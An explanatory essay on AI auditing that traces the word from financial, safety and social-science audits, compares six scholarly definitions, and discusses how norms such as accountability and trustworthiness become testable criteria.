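# What an AI audit is: testing AI systems against norms of responsibility, accountability, trustworthiness and safety

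## What is an audit, and how did the word come to be used of AI?

An audit is an independent examination of something specific, such as a company's accounts or a factory's safety procedures, against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. AI auditing applies this to artificial intelligence, meaning software that has learned from data to rank job applicants, flag welfare claims, read medical scans or answer questions in ordinary language. Regulators, accountancy firms, academics and journalists all do work they call AI auditing, but they often mean different things by it, mainly because they took the word "audit" from different sources.

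Audits generally have the same parts. An auditor examines a target. The auditee is the organisation that has to answer for the result, and the users are the people who will rely on the report. The criterion is a standard for the target, precise enough for evidence to settle whether the target meets it. The auditor collects the evidence, compares it with the criterion and reaches a conclusion.

Under the *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act 1845*, the directors of a British railway company handed their half-yearly accounts and balance sheet to auditors, whose duty was "to examine the same". The company, through its directors, was the auditee, the accounts were the target, and the ledgers and receipts behind the figures were the evidence. Section 108 let the auditors hire accountants at the company's expense. For their conclusion, the auditors could either write a special report on the accounts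 or "simply confirm" them. The result was then read aloud at the company's ordinary meeting to the shareholders, who were its users. Neither clause contains a criterion, so an auditor could check only that the balance sheet agreed with the books, or could do a very different audit and ask whether the books gave an accurate picture of the railway's finances.

### Financial audit

The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, because officials once gave their accounts aloud. *Auditing*, a history by Maltby and Chandler, traces reviews of accounts as far back as Babylon. The modern form grew up with the joint-stock company, in which many investors own a business and a few directors run it. Parliament made audits compulsory for such companies in the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, voluntary in 1856, and compulsory again in 1900. It did not require auditors to be professionally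 qualified accountants until 1947. To keep auditors independent, the Joint Stock Banks Act of 1844 required that shareholders choose two or more at a general meeting, that none of them be directors, and that every shareholder receive their report.

Maltby and Chandler trace the best-known explanation of why companies want audits to the accounting scholars Watts and Zimmerman. In this theory, owners get confirmation that the figures are reliable and managers get a way to prove their honesty, so a market for audits should arise even without a law requiring them. Armstrong, a critic of the theory, pointed out that management normally hires the auditor. The auditor is then another agent whose loyalty somebody has to check, and whoever does that must be checked too, without end.

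Armstrong's worry has some historical support. A nineteenth-century contributor to *The Accountant* described the professional accountant as a "guide, philosopher and friend" to company directors. Between 1876 and 1900, the auditors of Mintons Ltd filled their reports with advice on production strategy. Witnesses before parliamentary committees generally preferred compulsory audits to compulsory publication of accounts because publication would inform competitors, and any firm with trade secrets has the same reason to prefer an audit.

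Until the 1980s auditors mostly checked past transactions against a fixed baseline. Risk-based auditing, which spread in that decade, starts from the places where a serious error is most likely and puts the work there. *The development and evaluation of risk-based audit approaches*, a thesis from the University of the Free State in South Africa, sets out the vocabulary. An error is material if it could influence the economic decisions of people using the accounts. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material error. Textbooks commonly write it as a product:

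audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. If inherent risk is 50% and control risk is 40%, there is a 20% chance that the accounts reach the auditor with a material error in them. To keep the overall risk of an undetected error to 5%, the auditor then needs tests that miss no more than a quarter of such errors. If the company's checks miss 80% of errors instead, the tests can miss only an eighth. So the auditor has to study how the company runs itself before deciding how thoroughly to test the accounts. This shift towards studying how companies run themselves also drew auditors further into advising management.

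Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, called audits "rituals of verification". He argued that auditors may look into fraud but mainly give shareholders reassurance. He also argued that audits can distort an organisation by imposing their own values on it, and that society expects more from audits than they can deliver. Accountants call part of this problem the expectation gap, meaning the difference between the performance the auditor has in mind and the performance users of the accounts expect.

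The comfort an audit gives is useful because investors need to rely on figures they can't check themselves. It becomes dangerous when the evidence doesn't justify it, as happened at the American energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded Enron documents, gave up its licence to audit in August 2002 and collapsed. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public board to oversee auditors. Power had earlier described auditing as "invulnerable" to its own failure, and these events support him fairly well, since one firm disappeared but the demand for audits survived, backed by more law.

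### Safety audit

Safety audits go back to the factories of nineteenth-century Britain, where injury and death were common and workers formed unions to demand better conditions. Auditors use checklists, interviews and inspections to check whether a business follows its own safety policies and the law. Food producers and airlines now go through similar audits. Accidents often begin with a badly chosen requirement or a mistake in handling rather than a broken part, so safety auditors need to examine management and working habits as well as machinery.

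These audits also reassure people, but a checklist can become a box-ticking exercise that leaves everyone feeling safer than they are. Auditors also depend on the business for access to information. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit schemes in fields including finance, health, transport and environmental protection. Nearly all had specific standards defining what the audit covered; an audit of organic food, for example, follows a federal standard. Every scheme also had some way to get confidential information, such as a right to enter premises and inspect records. Outsiders who examine AI products have had much more trouble getting access.

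### The audit study

Social scientists use the word differently, for a field experiment, usually covert, that tests whether people discriminate. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the practice to the United States of the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights, so the groups had to rely on persuasion, which required facts. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which real people went looking for homes, and the results influenced federal policy.

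The usual method was to send out matched pairs of testers, one Black and one white, and compare how landlords or employers treated them. But no two people are alike in everything except race, testers who know a study's purpose may act differently, and the cost keeps samples small.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided these problems by sending résumés instead of people. They adapted real résumés and used them to answer more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually sending four to each, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively African-American name. Then they counted the employers' calls and e-mails offering an interview.

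Half of the 4,870 résumés had White names and half had African-American names. Employers responded to 9.65% of those with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. The rate for White names was 50% higher, which means that African-American names drew about a third fewer callbacks. (This is sometimes misreported as "50% less likely".) A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. Better résumés raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

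Because the names were assigned at random, the gap in callbacks has to come from the names. The finding is still narrow. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured callbacks, not job offers or wages, and a name is only a signal of race. The experiment gives evidence of discrimination across all the employers together, but it couldn't show that any particular employer discriminated. In 83% of cases nobody got a callback. Employers favoured the White names in 8.4% of cases and the African-American names in 3.5%, and with four résumés per advertisement, some of those differences will be luck.

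The two researchers used the term "audit studies" only for experiments with live testers, though later writers apply it to the pair's own work too. In both kinds of study, the relationship between auditor and auditee is nearly the reverse of the one in accounting. A company knows that its accountants are coming, usually pays them and hopes for a clean report. An employer in an audit study must not know it is being audited, and the researchers are looking for wrongdoing. They deceive people and waste their time without consent. Social scientists generally accept this because the risk is small and the knowledge valuable. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) adds that courts have found the classic studies legal.

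A clean result also means less here, because it shows only that researchers found no discrimination at the stage they tested. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 hiring studies. Only 13 of those studies went as far as the job offer, and the review found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

### From landlords to platforms

In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney applied the résumé experiment's question to software instead of employers, by examining the advertisements that Google showed beside searches for people's names. Penn HCI's *AI Auditing*, a set of university course slides, reports that the advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones.

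Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, turned this into a programme. Their opening example was SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. It listed flights from many airlines, and agents tended to pick the first one on the screen, so American arranged for its own flights to come first. The airline's president told Congress that this advantage was the reason for having built the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. By 2014 search engines and video sites were sorting far more than flights, and their owners treated the algorithms, the instructions that do the sorting, as trade secrets. Sandvig and colleagues proposed to study them from outside, much as researchers had studied landlords, and described five designs:

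- Code audit: researchers obtain the algorithm and examine it directly.
- Noninvasive user audit: researchers ask ordinary users what a platform showed them, or collect their records with permission.
- Scraping audit: a researcher's script sends a platform repeated queries and stores the answers.
- Sock puppet audit: computer programs pose as users whose characteristics the researchers vary.
- Crowdsourced or collaborative audit: paid or volunteer human testers do the job of the sock puppets.

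Only the last two come close to the classic experiment, and the paper, by its own account, stretches the word "audit" to cover some of the others. It describes the crowdsourced design as the most promising, partly because US computer-crime law might treat automated testing without a platform's permission as an offence, while a person paid to run the same searches would probably be safe.

The move to platforms also changed the target. Housing researchers in the 1970s wanted to know how common discrimination was, and no single landlord mattered much. Online, one search engine could hold as much as 98% of a national market, so a study of search was in practice an investigation of Google. Sandvig and colleagues expected "organized and powerful corporate opposition" and compared the work to investigative reporting or a prosecution. Algorithm auditors therefore shared the suspicion behind the audit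 study but, like financial auditors, examined one named company. The paper ends by noting that no "accounting standard" existed for algorithms, the same gap left by the two clauses of 1845.

At first, the term still referred to its origins in social science. Social Science Space's *A Social Science Audit for Facebook's News Feed?* (2014) describes a July 2014 discussion at Harvard, in which Sandvig took part, about "social science audits" of algorithms. People soon dropped the words "social science". By 2021, Vecchione and colleagues found people using "algorithmic audit" for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, from attempts to reverse-engineer one to simple tests of accuracy, and later definitions have had to distinguish between these uses.

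### Models and systems

Sandvig and colleagues considered reading the code the least reliable audit design when used alone, because programmers don't write explicit instructions to discriminate. When the discussion site Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did, and investigators had to run data through it to find out. The paper suggests that harmful discrimination may come from the combination of an algorithm and its data.

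People who work on AI now draw a related distinction between a model, which is the trained mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, and a system, which is the model together with its interface, safeguards, users and the procedures around it. A chatbot, for instance, is a system in which a language model produces the text, but filters, the company's instructions and the user's habits also affect what happens.

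Vecchione and colleagues describe a dispute over Amazon's face-recognition product that shows why this matters. The software scores how alike two faces are, and a threshold decides which scores count as a match. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran the product with the threshold at 80%, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that it recommended 99% for public-safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default, so customers were likely to use it. They disagreed about whether to judge the same model at its recommended setting or its default one.

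Vecchione and colleagues favor testing AI systems under actual conditions, and the evidence they cite about police practice supports them. Some departments have fed face-recognition software with artists' sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes. Judges who receive a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk also follow its recommendation inconsistently, which can skew sentences by race and age in ways that an auditor who tested only the risk score would miss.

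## What makes an examination of an AI system an audit?

Once people were using "audit" for almost any study of an algorithm, researchers began to define the word more carefully. They still disagree, so the same examination can be an audit under one definition and fail to be one under another. Six definitions cover most of the disagreement:

- Questioning from outside: Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms: Understanding Algorithmic Systems from the Outside In*, define an audit as "repeatedly and systematically querying an algorithm" and using its outputs to infer how it works inside.
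- Assessment and repair: Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022), in *Algorithm Auditing*, define it as "assessing, mitigating, and assuring an algorithm's legality, ethics, and safety". Mitigating means reducing the faults that the assessment finds, and assuring means declaring that the system conforms to a standard.
- Consistency with a baseline: for Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, an audit is a structured process in which someone checks past or present behaviour for consistency with predefined standards, regulations or norms.
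- Independent assessment for accountability: Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, require an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its open or implied aim.
- Compliance with fixed criteria: Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, describe a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or a similar framework.
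- Verification with inside access: Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want third parties to verify what the developers of the most capable AI claim about safety and security, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards, using information that the public can't see.

These definitions served different purposes. Birhane and colleagues were surveying existing audits and needed a rule for which studies to count. Lam and colleagues worked at the company BABL AI and had used their framework to audit hiring tools under a New York City law. Brundage and colleagues were setting a goal for the industry that went well beyond its present practice.

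### Testing outputs or examining organisations

Mökander distinguishes between narrow and broad conceptions of auditing. In a narrow audit, or technology audit, the auditor gives a system different inputs and judges the outputs. Metaxa and colleagues define auditing in this narrow sense. In a broad audit, or process audit, the auditor examines how an organisation builds, tests and manages its systems, including how it trains staff, assembles data and monitors a system after release. Koshiyama and colleagues take a broad view, in which an audit covers the whole development process.

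Narrow audits are good at finding unlawful discrimination, and an auditor can do one without the company's permission. They are worse at showing where a fault came from. Mökander retells a story from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil about a woman with a strong CV who couldn't get a job. A program that collected data from the web had confused her with someone with the same name and postcode, so her file in a vetting system used by many recruiters included an alleged crime. A tester who sent that system invented applicants would probably have missed the error, because it was in a real person's records. An auditor who studied how the company matched records to people would have had a better chance of finding it.

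Broad audits have the opposite weakness, because a company can follow sensible procedures and still release a system that treats people unfairly. Mökander therefore wants auditors to build narrow tests into broader audits. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure that combines the two, and tried it on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They treat it as a widely accepted premise that better procedures cause better outcomes, and say that a rigorous test of this would need long-term studies in several fields.

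Kim and colleagues, however, call their procedure "assurance" rather than an audit. They use "audit" only for a check on a system's outcomes, mainly after release, that determines what is wrong with it. Assurance also covers the process, runs from design onwards and aims at improvement. They would therefore class what Mökander would call a broad audit as assurance. They take the distinction from business accounting, but it fits accounting only loosely, since risk-based financial auditors also study a company's internal checks. It is also awkward because other writers use "assurance" for the confidence that an audit gives its readers.

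### The criterion

Metaxa and colleagues' definition doesn't mention a criterion. Under this definition, researchers who query a search engine only to learn how it ranks pages have audited it. The other five definitions all include some kind of criterion, but they differ on how exact it must be and who may write it.

Birhane and colleagues accept anything from a list of general AI principles to a precise numerical threshold as audit criteria, provided that the auditor names it. Lam and colleagues are much stricter. They require criteria that can be decided on evidence, so that the auditor can form "an unambiguous opinion" on each one, and a system complies only if it satisfies all of them. The criteria must also be standardised and public, so that anyone reading the result can see what the auditor checked.

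Mökander would let an auditor use a company's own values and policies as the baseline. For Brundage and colleagues, checking a company's own claims is half of an auditor's job. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* would call this an assessment, and less rigorous than an audit, because the company sets its own goals. It gives the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which often settles privacy cases on condition that the company obtains an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period.

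The German Marshall Fund's concern is reasonable, because a company that promises very little can keep all its promises. But checking companies' claims is still useful, since customers rely on them. Brundage and colleagues largely avoid the problem of weak promises by also requiring outside standards and by letting auditors define their own measures instead of only validating the company's.

The auditor should state the criterion before seeing the results, whoever wrote it. Otherwise they could choose a standard that produces the verdict they prefer. *Auditing algorithms* (Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, 2022), a discussion paper from four British regulators, adds that without commonly agreed standards an audit "cannot provide assurance, only advice". Open-ended research can't show that a system has met a standard, but it can be more valuable than an audit, especially when it uncovers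 a harm that nobody had thought to write a standard for.

### Independence

Mökander, Birhane and colleagues, Lam and colleagues, and Brundage and colleagues all require the auditor to be independent, but they disagree on whether an internal auditor can qualify. Birhane and colleagues require the auditor to be "operationally distinct" from the team that engineered the system, so a separate team inside the same company can qualify. Mökander also allows internal auditors on this condition. Lam and colleagues class internal audits as self-assessment. They require an external auditor who either has no contract with the auditee or works under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues also accept only third parties. The British regulators are the least strict, using "audit" for any assessment of an algorithmic system, including one by the company's own staff.

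Koshiyama and colleagues define auditing to include both assessing and repairing a system, which makes it harder for auditors to be independent. An auditor who helps to fix a system and then declares that it conforms to a standard is judging their own work. Lam and colleagues suspect a milder form of this problem when auditors only run the tests themselves. Such auditors may "lack the critical distance" to judge whether the tests were any good, so Lam and colleagues prefer the company to do the testing and the auditor to examine the evidence.

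One drawback of their solution is that the auditor depends on what the company chooses to hand over. Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to rely less on companies' statements as the stakes rise. Both arguments are reasonable, but they address different dangers, the first that auditors will go easy on their own tests and the second that companies will hide something.

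The people who judge a system should at least be different from the people who built it, because otherwise an audit would be indistinguishable from ordinary product testing. Any further separation between them affects how much readers should trust the conclusion, but it seems better to still count an internal audit as an audit.

### The target

Birhane and colleagues left out studies of "prototypical" algorithms, meaning hypothetical models that researchers had trained for the study. They think an audit needs a specific target, ideally one connected to a real deployment. They accept stand-ins when the real product is closed, as in a study that examined Proctorio, software for monitoring students during exams, by testing the open-source OpenCV software on which it was built.

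A stand-in is weaker evidence, because a company may have changed the part or added safeguards around it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) draws a similar lesson from aerospace, where certification requires evidence at the same level as the requirement, so engineers have to test the whole system to look for faults in it. AI developers seldom do this. The paper cites a count in which over 57% of the measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system.

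The target of an audit doesn't have to be in public use. Birhane and colleagues allow audits before deployment, and Brundage and colleagues think auditors should look beyond products to the whole organisation, including its information security and how it makes decisions about safety. A powerful model that a developer uses only internally could still cause harm or be stolen. It matters more that the auditor can say exactly what they examined, because no particular company has to answer for a finding about "AI hiring tools" in general.

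### Accountability and the duty to fix faults

Birhane and colleagues count a study as an audit only if its result is meant to contribute to consequential judgements about the technology. This excludes many academic papers on fairness, performance or safety in the abstract, but includes work that nobody labelled an audit. They therefore searched two large digital libraries for titles containing words such as "bias", "fairness" and "case study" as well as "audit". From these results and a manual search of conference proceedings, they identified 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022.

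An aim is difficult to test for, especially an implicit one. If an audit were defined by its aim, two researchers could run the same experiment on the same product and get the same numbers, but only the one who hoped to hold the company to account would have done an audit. Auditors also have different aims. Activist researchers want to expose injustice, while Lam and colleagues openly want their criterion audit to provide comfort, as a financial audit does. A reported conclusion is easier to check for than an aim, and people can use it for accountability whatever the auditor's aim was.

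A duty to fix faults would be a much larger addition. Koshiyama and colleagues (2022) included "remedial action" in the audit itself. A longer version, *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024), changed the definition to "assessing, monitoring and assuring" but kept mitigation as one of the four activities of auditing. In its sequence, somebody assesses the system, somebody puts mitigations in place, and then the auditing process checks whether the system conforms.

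Facebook's civil rights audit is a useful test of this requirement, although it wasn't specifically about algorithms. The company commissioned it in 2018, and the two outside auditors published an 89-page final report in July 2020. They called some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The company's chief operating officer promised to adopt more of their proposals but said Facebook would not make every change. The German Marshall Fund argues that this shows how little an audit achieves when nobody can enforce its findings.

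An examination can be an audit even if the company doesn't fix the problems it finds. If repair were part of the definition, a company could stop a damning audit from counting as one by ignoring it. The lack of a predetermined standard, which the German Marshall Fund also criticises, is a better reason to doubt that Facebook was audited. The auditors were independent and critical, but nobody had decided in advance what Facebook would have to do to pass.

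### Evaluation, red-teaming and other neighbours

Despite these disputes, an AI audit has much the same defining features as a financial audit: independence, evidence, a named target, stated criteria and a reported conclusion. Several other practices share some of these features.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation", the widest category, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. They use "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An assessment can involve either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment that a qualified party carries out to give assurance. Auditors routinely use evaluations, but an evaluation becomes an audit only when someone independent compares the result with a criterion.

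Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary might, to find ways to make it fail. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for scoring countries' AI policies, treats audits and red-teaming as separate requirements. A policy scores higher on audits if it makes them compulsory for more high-risk uses, and higher on red-teaming if it specifies the methods and scenarios more fully. Koshiyama and colleagues describe red-teaming as a way to deal with unknown risks, and this is why it is a poor substitute for an audit. A red team that finds nothing hasn't shown that the system is safe, because a more skilled team might still break it. An auditor can still use the results as evidence. For example, an audit criterion could require that a team with specified skills spend 100 hours trying to get instructions for making a weapon from the system, and fail.

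An impact assessment sets out whom a system might harm and how, and the organisation responsible for the system usually does it. Lam and colleagues point out that its output is open-ended, typically a list of risks in order of priority, whereas an audit has to determine an outcome, such as pass or fail. In laws and policies, though, "audit" may mean either a self-assessment of this kind or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data, according to the German Marshall Fund.

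Certification comes after an audit. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) describes it as a final confirmation, based on an initial or continuing audit, that a system, method or organisation has met a set of requirements. An audit can also end in failure, with no certificate. The European Union's AI Act combines the two steps. Independent organisations that member states designate, called "notified bodies", check the documentation, risk management and testing of certain high-risk systems before they go on the market. The Act calls this conformity assessment. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) treats it as a form of external audit, and Mökander described the 2021 draft of the Act as sketching an auditing ecosystem "in all but name".

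An audit starts with a criterion and needs no suspicion, whereas an incident investigation starts with an event or a suspicion and works back to what happened. An investigation can still contain an audit. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum gives the example of Australia's competition regulator, which inspected the algorithms of the hotel-booking site Trivago and found that the site's rankings favoured hotels that paid it higher commissions rather than the cheapest rates available.

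### Five cases

The differences between the definitions are easier to see with specific examples. Suppose that:

- a developer's engineers run their own model on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, and publish the score;
- a journalist sends a city's benefits chatbot hundreds of invented questions and compares its answers with the published rules;
- an outside auditor reviews a company's own bias tests of its hiring software against criteria drawn from New York City's law, and the company publishes the result;
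- a company pays outside specialists to break its chatbot in any way they can and to report privately;
- a government institute tests an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, with the developer's cooperation, and publishes a summary.

Brundage and colleagues wrote their definition for frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are at most a year behind the best. The table applies their other conditions to all five cases.

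| Case | Metaxa and colleagues | Koshiyama and colleagues | Mökander | Birhane and colleagues | Lam and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own benchmark score | Arguably: queries, but infers little | Partly: assessment only | No: not independent | No: not independent | No: not independent | No: not a third party |
| Journalist's test of a public service | Yes | Partly: assessment only | Yes | Yes | No: no formal access | No: public access only |
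| Legally required bias check | No: auditor queries nothing | Partly: no repair | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the auditor is accredited | Yes, if the auditor sees enough inside information |
| Paid red-team | Arguably: queries, but seeks failures | Partly: one activity among several | No: no baseline | Doubtful: no stated expectations | No: no criteria | No: no claim or standard to check |
| Government pre-release test | Yes | Partly: no declaration of conformity | Only with a baseline | Only with stated expectations | Only with public criteria and an outcome | Only if it checks claims or standards |

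No case satisfies all six definitions. The bias check comes closest to what a financial auditor would recognise as an audit, but it doesn't meet Metaxa and colleagues' definition because the auditor only reads evidence and doesn't test the software directly. If the auditor did, the check would meet that definition too.

The sharpest disagreement is over the journalist's test. Verma and colleagues use "audit" for ProPublica's examination of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Lam and colleagues, following an earlier paper, hold that tests by outsiders without adequate access are not conventionally audits. They also acknowledge that journalists usually call this work "analysis" or "investigation", while researchers often cite it as exemplary auditing. The journalist in the example is independent and has a named target, a criterion and a published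 conclusion, so it makes more sense to call the test an audit with limited access. Limited access restricts what the journalist can conclude, but the conclusion may still be sound within those limits.

A government test is part of an audit only if it applies a criterion set in advance. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that developers then fixed, a benefit that doesn't require an audit. An institute that measures how well a model can help with a cyberattack has done an evaluation. Those measurements become part of an audit if someone had already set a level of ability above which the developer must add safeguards, and the institute reports whether the model has reached it.

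### Is the word too vague to be useful?

Vecchione and colleagues complained in 2021 that the meaning of "audit" had become ambiguous, and the German Marshall Fund calls the algorithmic audit "ill-defined and inexact". They worry that if anything can be called an audit, a company can order a weak one and advertise that its product has passed. This practice, known as audit washing, could leave the public worse off than no audit would, because people may stop looking for a problem once they think somebody has checked.

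Later work suggests that the word is no more precise now. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists audits of compliance, of safety and security, of how people interact with AI, and of AI's large-scale impact, so checking a system against laws and policies is only one kind of audit. Davis and colleagues screened more than 4,000 documents for audits that look at how the parts of an AI system work together, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. The proposals included scorecards, mobile applications and software plug-ins, which are hardly versions of a single method, though some variety was inevitable because Davis and colleagues deliberately accepted whatever the documents called an audit.

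Mökander replies that some vagueness is unavoidable in a fast-moving field to which computer scientists, lawyers and accountants have all brought their own habits. A strict definition would exclude useful work. One that required inside access would leave out outsiders who test a product against its owner's wishes, and one that required querying the system would leave out the inspection of training data. But he accepts that without a shared understanding of what an audit is, nobody can easily verify a claim that a system "has been audited".

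This reply works better for researchers than for companies and legislators. A researcher who uses the word "audit" loosely normally describes the method in the same paper, so readers can judge it. A buyer who sees "independently audited" on a sales page often has no other information about what was done. The word causes less trouble in fields such as organic food, where the name of the audit refers to a known standard.

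The disciplines therefore don't seem to need a single definition. It would help more if anyone who claims a system was audited had to say who audited it, what they examined, which criterion they used and what they were allowed to see. A law that required only "an audit" would let a company choose whichever of the six definitions was cheapest to meet. New York City's hiring law specifies some of these details by requiring a bias audit by an independent auditor no more than a year before an employer uses the software.

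## How are responsibility, accountability, trustworthiness and safety turned into testable criteria?

The laws and policies that call for audits usually start from norms, or general expectations, that AI should be responsible, accountable, trustworthy and safe. An auditor can't check a hiring tool against a word like "trustworthy" until somebody decides what the word means for that tool, what evidence would show it, and how much of that evidence is enough. Each of these decisions can change the result of the audit.

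### Four norms that apply to different things

Responsibility concerns people's duties. An engineer is responsible for testing new versions of a system if this testing is part of the job, whether or not anyone checks.

Accountability is a relation between an agent and a "forum" that can demand answers from it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says the forum must be able to request information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. His example is clause 61 of Magna Carta, under which the English barons elected twenty-five of their number. Any four of the twenty-five could take a complaint to the king and claim "immediate redress". If he refused, the twenty-five could use force. Kun thinks the force was essential, because "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability".

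Official definitions differ on whether accountability is separate from responsibility. *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, notes that guidance from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, separates the two, while a joint US and EU definition describes accountability as "allocated responsibility". NTIA itself defines accountability as a process of holding organisations answerable, which "may require enforceable consequences". Keeping the two norms separate is more useful, because a company can give its head of AI risk clear duties and still face no questions from anyone outside.

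A system is trustworthy if people have good reason to rely on it. This differs from trust, since people often trust things that don't deserve it. Trustworthiness also depends on the use. A translation program may be trustworthy enough for a restaurant menu but not for a medicine label. NTIA takes its definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which lists several qualities, including reliability, security, privacy, fairness and safety.

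A system is safe if the risk of harm from it is acceptably low. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and tests can help estimate both. No test can determine how much risk is acceptable, so someone has to choose, and the people who choose are often different from those who would suffer the harm.

Auditors find evidence of responsibility and accountability in job descriptions, contracts, minutes, complaint files and interviews with staff, not in a model's outputs. Suppose two hospitals install the same tool for spotting urgent scans, with the same settings. In one, a named doctor can switch the tool off, and patients can complain to a panel that can order changes. In the other, nobody has either power. The tool gives the same answers in both hospitals, so an auditor couldn't tell which hospital was which by testing it on any number of scans.

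Questioning the AI itself doesn't help much either. A chatbot has no job to lose and no money to pay a fine, even if it writes that it takes full responsibility. Kun writes about AI being accountable and complains that we can't question or sanction it, but in the mechanism he proposes, the forum questions "a responsible party", such as the developer.

### Where the norms come from

An auditor can take norms from four main sources: law, technical standards, company policy and ethical principles. For a hiring tool, discrimination law is an obvious source. *Auditing AI*, by Bringas Colmenarejo, Buijsman and Ruggieri, lists several technical standards that could support an audit, including an international report on bias in AI and a recommended practice for assessing the effects of AI on human well-being. A company can also write its own rules and can usually change them at will.

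Standards seem the most convenient of these sources because experts have already done some of the work of making them precise. But Lam and colleagues worry that companies will shape standards in their own interests. Nonnecke (2024) points out in *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming* that an established information-security standard hasn't stopped cybersecurity incidents from rising. This is fairly weak evidence against the standard, since incidents might have risen faster without it, but it's a reason not to treat compliance as proof of security.

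The best-known set of ethical principles for AI in Europe comes from an expert group that the European Commission appointed. In 2019 the group published seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices about the system, and can step in or overrule it.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system works reliably, resists attack and has a fallback if something goes wrong.
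- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls its quality and who can see it.
- Transparency: people can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with AI.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to the people who need it.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the organisation considers effects on society, democracy and the environment.
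- Accountability: outsiders can audit the system, the organisation reports harms, and people can get redress.

The group treated trustworthiness as the overall goal, with safety and accountability as parts of it. None of the seven requirements is yet a testable criterion. "Human oversight", for instance, might mean that a person reviews every decision, reviews one in a hundred, or can switch the system off.

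People who turn such lists into audits tend to drop the items that are hard to test. *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, says an audit must cover privacy, fairness, transparency and safety. These correspond to four of the seven requirements, leaving out human oversight, effects on society and accountability. An auditor can learn little about any of those three by running the software. The commentary notes that writers often use "accountability" and "transparency" as synonyms, but this is a mistake under Kun's definition, because a company could publish everything about its system and still suffer no consequences for what readers find.

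### From a norm to a verdict

Social scientists have long had to measure concepts, such as ideology and democracy, that are as vague as trustworthiness. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose using these methods to evaluate AI that generates text and images. They distinguish four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which connects the word to things people can observe. The instruments are the procedures for observing those things, such as instructions for human annotators or a scoring rule. The measurements are the results.

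The main example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first picks the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator then uses research into language to find patterns in demeaning text, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The number of times each pattern appears in an output is an indicator, meaning a quantity to observe, and the sum of these counts gives the extent of demeaning text. The evaluator decides who should do the counting only after defining what to count. Sociolinguists know the patterns best, members of the groups may notice things sociolinguists miss, and crowdworkers cost least.

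Wallach and colleagues want the definition of a term such as "safety" settled before a test is built, because users and members of affected groups can debate a definition much more easily than code. If an engineer goes straight from the term to a test, the choice of meaning is hidden in the software.

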